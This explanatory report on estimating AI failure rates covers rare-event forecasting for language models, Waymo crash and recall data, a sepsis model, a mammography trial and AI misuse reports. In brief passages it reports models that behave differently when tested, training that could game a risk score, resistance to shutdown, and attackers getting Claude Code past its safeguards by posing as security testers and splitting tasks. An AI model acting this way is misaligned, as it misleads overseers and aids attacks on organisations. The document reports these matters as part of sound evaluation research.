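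In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare failures in stages, without access to the model's internal workings. They test a set of prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate more like them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, and 20% of the final prompts cause a failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long replies. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea within a reply, by generating more continuations of unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

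Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts with a mathematical procedure rather than by sampling what people write, so they warn that their figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often failures happen in use. One OpenAI method tests models on conversations like those of its users, but Eshra and colleagues point out that this method becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough.

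### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply on one attempt in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. Unlike a pass or fail result, p shows how close each request came to causing a failure.

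They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For the riskiest requests, the theory of extreme values suggests that

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to requests too rare for the test to contain.

In this hypothetical example, the first two rows come from a test with 1,000 requests and the last two are forecasts:

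| Share of requests at least this risky | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% |

The first two probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when requests became ten times rarer. On the straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold step, to −2.25 and then to about −1.69. The developer would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to get harmful help about one time in 50.

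Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

With 100,000 requests at one in 100,000 each, this is 63%, although no single request is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts were off by an average of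 at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide a real danger, while overestimates cause false alarms and wasted effort. The method did fairly well by this standard, since only 34% of its forecasts were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which assumed that all the scores follow a normal distribution, were too low 72% of the time.

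Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that would indicate such help. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

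The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while a popular chatbot receives billions. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but did not check because it would have cost too much. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and acknowledge that real attackers change their requests in response to the model.

### Later tests of the forecasts

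Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but it shows that a forecast can be badly wrong even when the number of prompts grows only eightfold.

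They trace such failures to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. If the riskiest prompts are worse than the line predicts, the forecast is too low. The second is that the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computed attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a test of 891 usually contained at least one. When a test contained none, the forecast described only the ordinary prompts and missed the danger from attacks.

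Schwarzer and Niekum also show that when both assumptions hold, the usual way of fitting the line to ten scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high. This may explain why so few of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. It also suggests that the forecasts failed on real prompts because the assumptions did not hold, rather than by chance.

To fix this, they train the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained this way might improve its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply, so developers should also check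 it with measures not used in training.

Angell and colleagues got better results with a related forecast. They had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, and used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test, because a random 30% would include some wording of practically every request.

However, rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised that chance for Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tested only the original wording, however precisely, would have missed this risk.

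### Sampling error and coverage error

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing only some inputs of a given kind. Coverage error arises when the tests leave out kinds of input that users or attackers will submit. Running more tests of the same kind reduces sampling error but not coverage error.

If a share c of the inputs in use are of kinds that the tests include, then

failure rate in use = c · (rate on covered inputs) + (1 − c) · (rate on the others).

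The developers of the mushroom app might test it only in daylight, although 1% of users' photographs are taken at dusk. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate in daylight is at most 0.3%, but the rate at dusk could be up to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 1.3%, and even after a million clean tests in daylight it could still be 1.0%. Testing a few hundred dusk photographs would reduce this upper limit far more than the extra 999,000 daylight ones.

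Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with ordinary software. An operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of inputs, such as tests and real use, can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the number of uses is large enough.

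Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes their test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Developers can estimate how much of ordinary use their tests cover by drawing a random sample of real inputs. If all 1,000 inputs in a sample belong to kinds that the tests include, the rule of three again gives an upper limit, and at most about 0.3% of ordinary use is of other kinds. People still have to decide which inputs count as the same kind, and the phrasing of the Phi-4 request shows that a difference that looks trivial can matter. The estimate also describes only past users, and an attacker can look for the kinds of input that the tests missed and send only those.

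## Records from systems in use

A system in use receives kinds of input that its testers left out. In one case that few test designers would have thought of, a Waymo robotaxi was obeying a police officer's hand signals at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car ended up in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then changed the software and filed a safety recall.

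A list of such failures is hard to interpret alone. To calculate a failure rate, investigators must also count exposures, the times the system could have failed. To judge that rate, they need a fair comparison group, such as people doing the same work in the same conditions. They also need a way to notice failures. If the mushroom app calls a poisonous species edible, its developers may never learn that a user ended up in hospital.

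Gradual changes are especially easy to miss. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the examples of dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes slowly changing in satellite images. It proposes monitors that check for a drop in performance while the system runs. But someone has to supply correct answers to compare the system's outputs with, and methods for estimating accuracy without those answers are unreliable.

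### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars are easier to study than most AI systems, because companies can count miles, police keep records of human crashes, and a serious collision is hard to overlook. Waymo analyses its own record and updates the results regularly. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the figure for comparable human drivers was 3.77:

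reduction = 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%

That is about 182 crashes instead of an expected 1,023.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that US regulators require. It includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo adjusts this figure to match where in each city its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

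A second adjustment allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It raises the human rate by almost half. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. But Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it again finds 82% fewer. The adjustment therefore can't account for much of Waymo's advantage.

The human group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures Waymo's cars against current traffic, not against a careful driver. Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, which requires far more data than a comparison of injuries.

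Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises another problem in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo pools all versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling makes the average more precise, but a fault in the latest update would hardly affect it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns cars that drove on before a school bus had withdrawn its stop sign. The recall covers only software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

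The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies met this standard. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

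The injury result is very close to Waymo's own, although different researchers produced it using a different method. The results for single cities are much less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for busy districts probably widens the gap. Both analyses depend on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

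The other companies in the IIHS study don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. If junction crashes make up 40% of human drivers' crashes and 10% of a company's, its cars are handling junctions well relative to other situations. They could still crash more often than human drivers in every situation, including at junctions.

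### Closed freeway lanes

The 82% applies only to surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out because it has driven relatively few miles on them. Its cars have repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving and installed new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down when uncertain. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

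The failures came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate incident, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing the danger to construction workers, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no permanent fix.

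Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so adding freeways to its analysis would not have revealed the problem. An injury rate does not include cases where a car drives past a road crew and happens not to hit anyone. The regulator's ban and Waymo's 82% figure can therefore both be justified.

Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for this failure, because miles driven on open freeways provide no evidence about closures. The failure rate depends on how many closed lanes the cars approached, which the public figures don't include. The 11 incidents would be a failure rate of about 1% if the cars approached 1,000 closed lanes between October and 9 November, and 11% if they approached 100.

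The incidents weren't independent either. Twelve of the 13 cars in the spring incidents went wrong on two days, because cars with the same software met the same signs and cones. Human drivers misread road signs too, but one driver's mistake doesn't mean thousands of others will make it at the same spot.

Engineers can check a repair against the recorded incidents, but the next closure will have a different layout. Claims Journal reports that most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. A third recall shows that a car can recognise a hazard and still respond inadequately. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop.

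### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital warning system can fail much less visibly than a car. If it misses a patient with sepsis, the patient gets worse and doctors eventually diagnose the sepsis, but they may not think of the case as a software failure. To find such failures, someone has to go back through the records.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model, but few outsiders had checked it. The team compared the model's warnings with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays at the university.

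| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its warnings were right. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to hospitals. Only 183 of the warnings were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients a warning could help most.

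Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The study covers a single hospital system and an old version of the model, so it isn't evidence about the warning systems that hospitals use in 2026, but it remains a useful example of how far a supplier's figures can differ from a customer's.

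Wong and colleagues had a full count of exposures and a reliable way to find the missed cases. They measured the model's accuracy but not whether its warnings improved patients' outcomes. Accuracy alone can't show this, because doctors might already know what an accurate model tells them, and even an inaccurate model might save a few lives.

### The Swedish mammography trial

To find out whether a system improves care, researchers can assign people at random to care with or without it. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women did this for AI in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

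In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, the usual practice in Sweden. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In interim results, this cut their reading workload by 44%.

The trial counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval" cancers that doctors diagnosed later, before the next screening was due.

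| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of false alarms was no higher with AI.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in unmeasured ways, such as family history or how soon a woman sees a doctor about a lump. Any later difference in their outcomes must then come from the AI-supported procedure or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. Waymo's analysts had to adjust for differences between their groups, and could do so only for those they knew about.

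Some of the extra cancers found at screening may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one of these raises the 80.5% but exposes her to unnecessary treatment. A drop in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit, because these cancers have already become noticeable. They were 12% less common with AI, but even a trial of this size had only 175 of them, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. It supports the claim that radiologists can do much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers or deaths.

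Another clinic may also get different results. The trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, all in one country. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI would be added to a different procedure and compared with a different standard. A clinic with other machines faces the same kind of distribution shift as a hospital with new tissue scanners. Randomisation gives a fair comparison among the women in the trial, but other clinics still have to judge how closely their own patients and equipment resemble the trial's.

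### Company reports of misuse

Researchers can't randomly assign people to be attackers, and real attackers try to avoid being counted. The main public evidence about how attackers use leading models comes from the models' developers. Their misuse reports describe what real criminals and spies tried to do, unlike attack tests run before a release.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Its staff had noticed suspicious activity in September and traced it to a set of accounts. The group had used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group got past the safeguards by pretending to do security testing and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but found that some of the passwords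 it reported obtaining didn't work.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It said most were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities. Google's security researchers reported in November 2025 on malicious programs that request code from a language model while they run. One, still experimental, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code. Another, which Google linked to Russian state hackers, used an open-weight Chinese model. Google's investigators study malicious software as well as accounts, so they can find misuse of other companies' models.

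These cases prove that certain kinds of misuse happen. They don't show how common misuse is, because

published cases = U · m · d · p,

where U is the number of users, m the share who are malicious, d the share of those whom the company catches, and p the share of caught cases that it publishes. Suppose a company publishes 40 cases, half of those it has caught. If it catches half of all malicious users, there are 160. If it catches 1%, there are 8,000. A rise from 40 cases to 80 could mean more crime, better detection or a longer report.

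Outsiders know neither d nor p. A company could estimate d by having testers secretly misuse accounts and counting how many of those accounts its investigators find, though skilled criminals may hide better than the testers. Companies also have an incentive to publish dramatic cases, which show that they are vigilant and, less directly, that their models are powerful. They have less reason to publish embarrassing ones, such as a case their staff missed for a year.

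OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. Calculating this doesn't require the total number of users, but the ratio is reliable only if both uses are equally easy to recognise. Attempts to scam people can be harder to recognise, because a scammer may ask only for a polite e-mail, while someone checking a message asks directly whether it is a scam.

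None of these companies can see how an attacker uses an open-weight model on his own computer. If their safeguards improve and criminals move to such models, the number of cases in their reports could fall while misuse grows.

### The Binance theft

Even when an attack is widely known, people may disagree about how much of the harm to blame on AI. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the theft followed months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool (Futurism, November 2026).

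The tool belonged to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. In his view, the theft is evidence of the danger of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, not of AI making criminals more capable.

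How much of the $6.3 billion loss AI caused depends on what the thieves would have done without the AI tool. After months of preparation, they might have found another way in, in which case the tool contributed little. If they had no other way in, the tool was necessary for the whole loss. The sham interviews may have been just as necessary, so attributing the full loss to each necessary step would count the same money several times. The public accounts don't establish how much the tool contributed, and one of the main accounts comes from the victim, which has an interest in how people describe the theft.

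A misuse report based on attackers' accounts could easily miss a case like this, since the hijacked AI was running for its legitimate owner.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI across all fields. One of the best known, the AI Incident Database, relies largely on news stories. It can record kinds of failure that no single company would see, but it doesn't count how often people were exposed to the systems, and it has no comparison group. It can also miss failures that journalists don't notice. A robotaxi in the wrong lane makes the news quickly, but the 1,709 patients whom Epic's model missed would have remained unknown if nobody had searched the hospital's records.

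*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates an incident rate for driverless cars by dividing the number of incidents in the database by the miles that companies reported driving in California, which serve as the missing exposure data. The number of incidents rose over time while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. Together, the trends suggest that incidents increased because the cars drove more, not because they became more dangerous.

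The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper gives a figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warns that the two are hardly comparable. The driverless rate is inflated because it counts near misses and software faults that no human driver would report, and because the incidents come from several states while the miles come only from California. It also leaves out incidents that never reached the news, which lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

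*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks the evidence on driverless cars by what it can show. Regulatory monitoring shows what is happening in operation, incident reports show that particular safety problems exist, and only studies that count exposures can support a comparison with human drivers. Even those studies are valid only for the places, roads and conditions they cover, as the freeway incidents showed for Waymo.

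A single report can be enough for designing tests, though. Engineers who read about the hidden police officer can recreate that scene in a simulator without knowing how often it happens, and try it with a lorry, a bus or heavy rain blocking the view.
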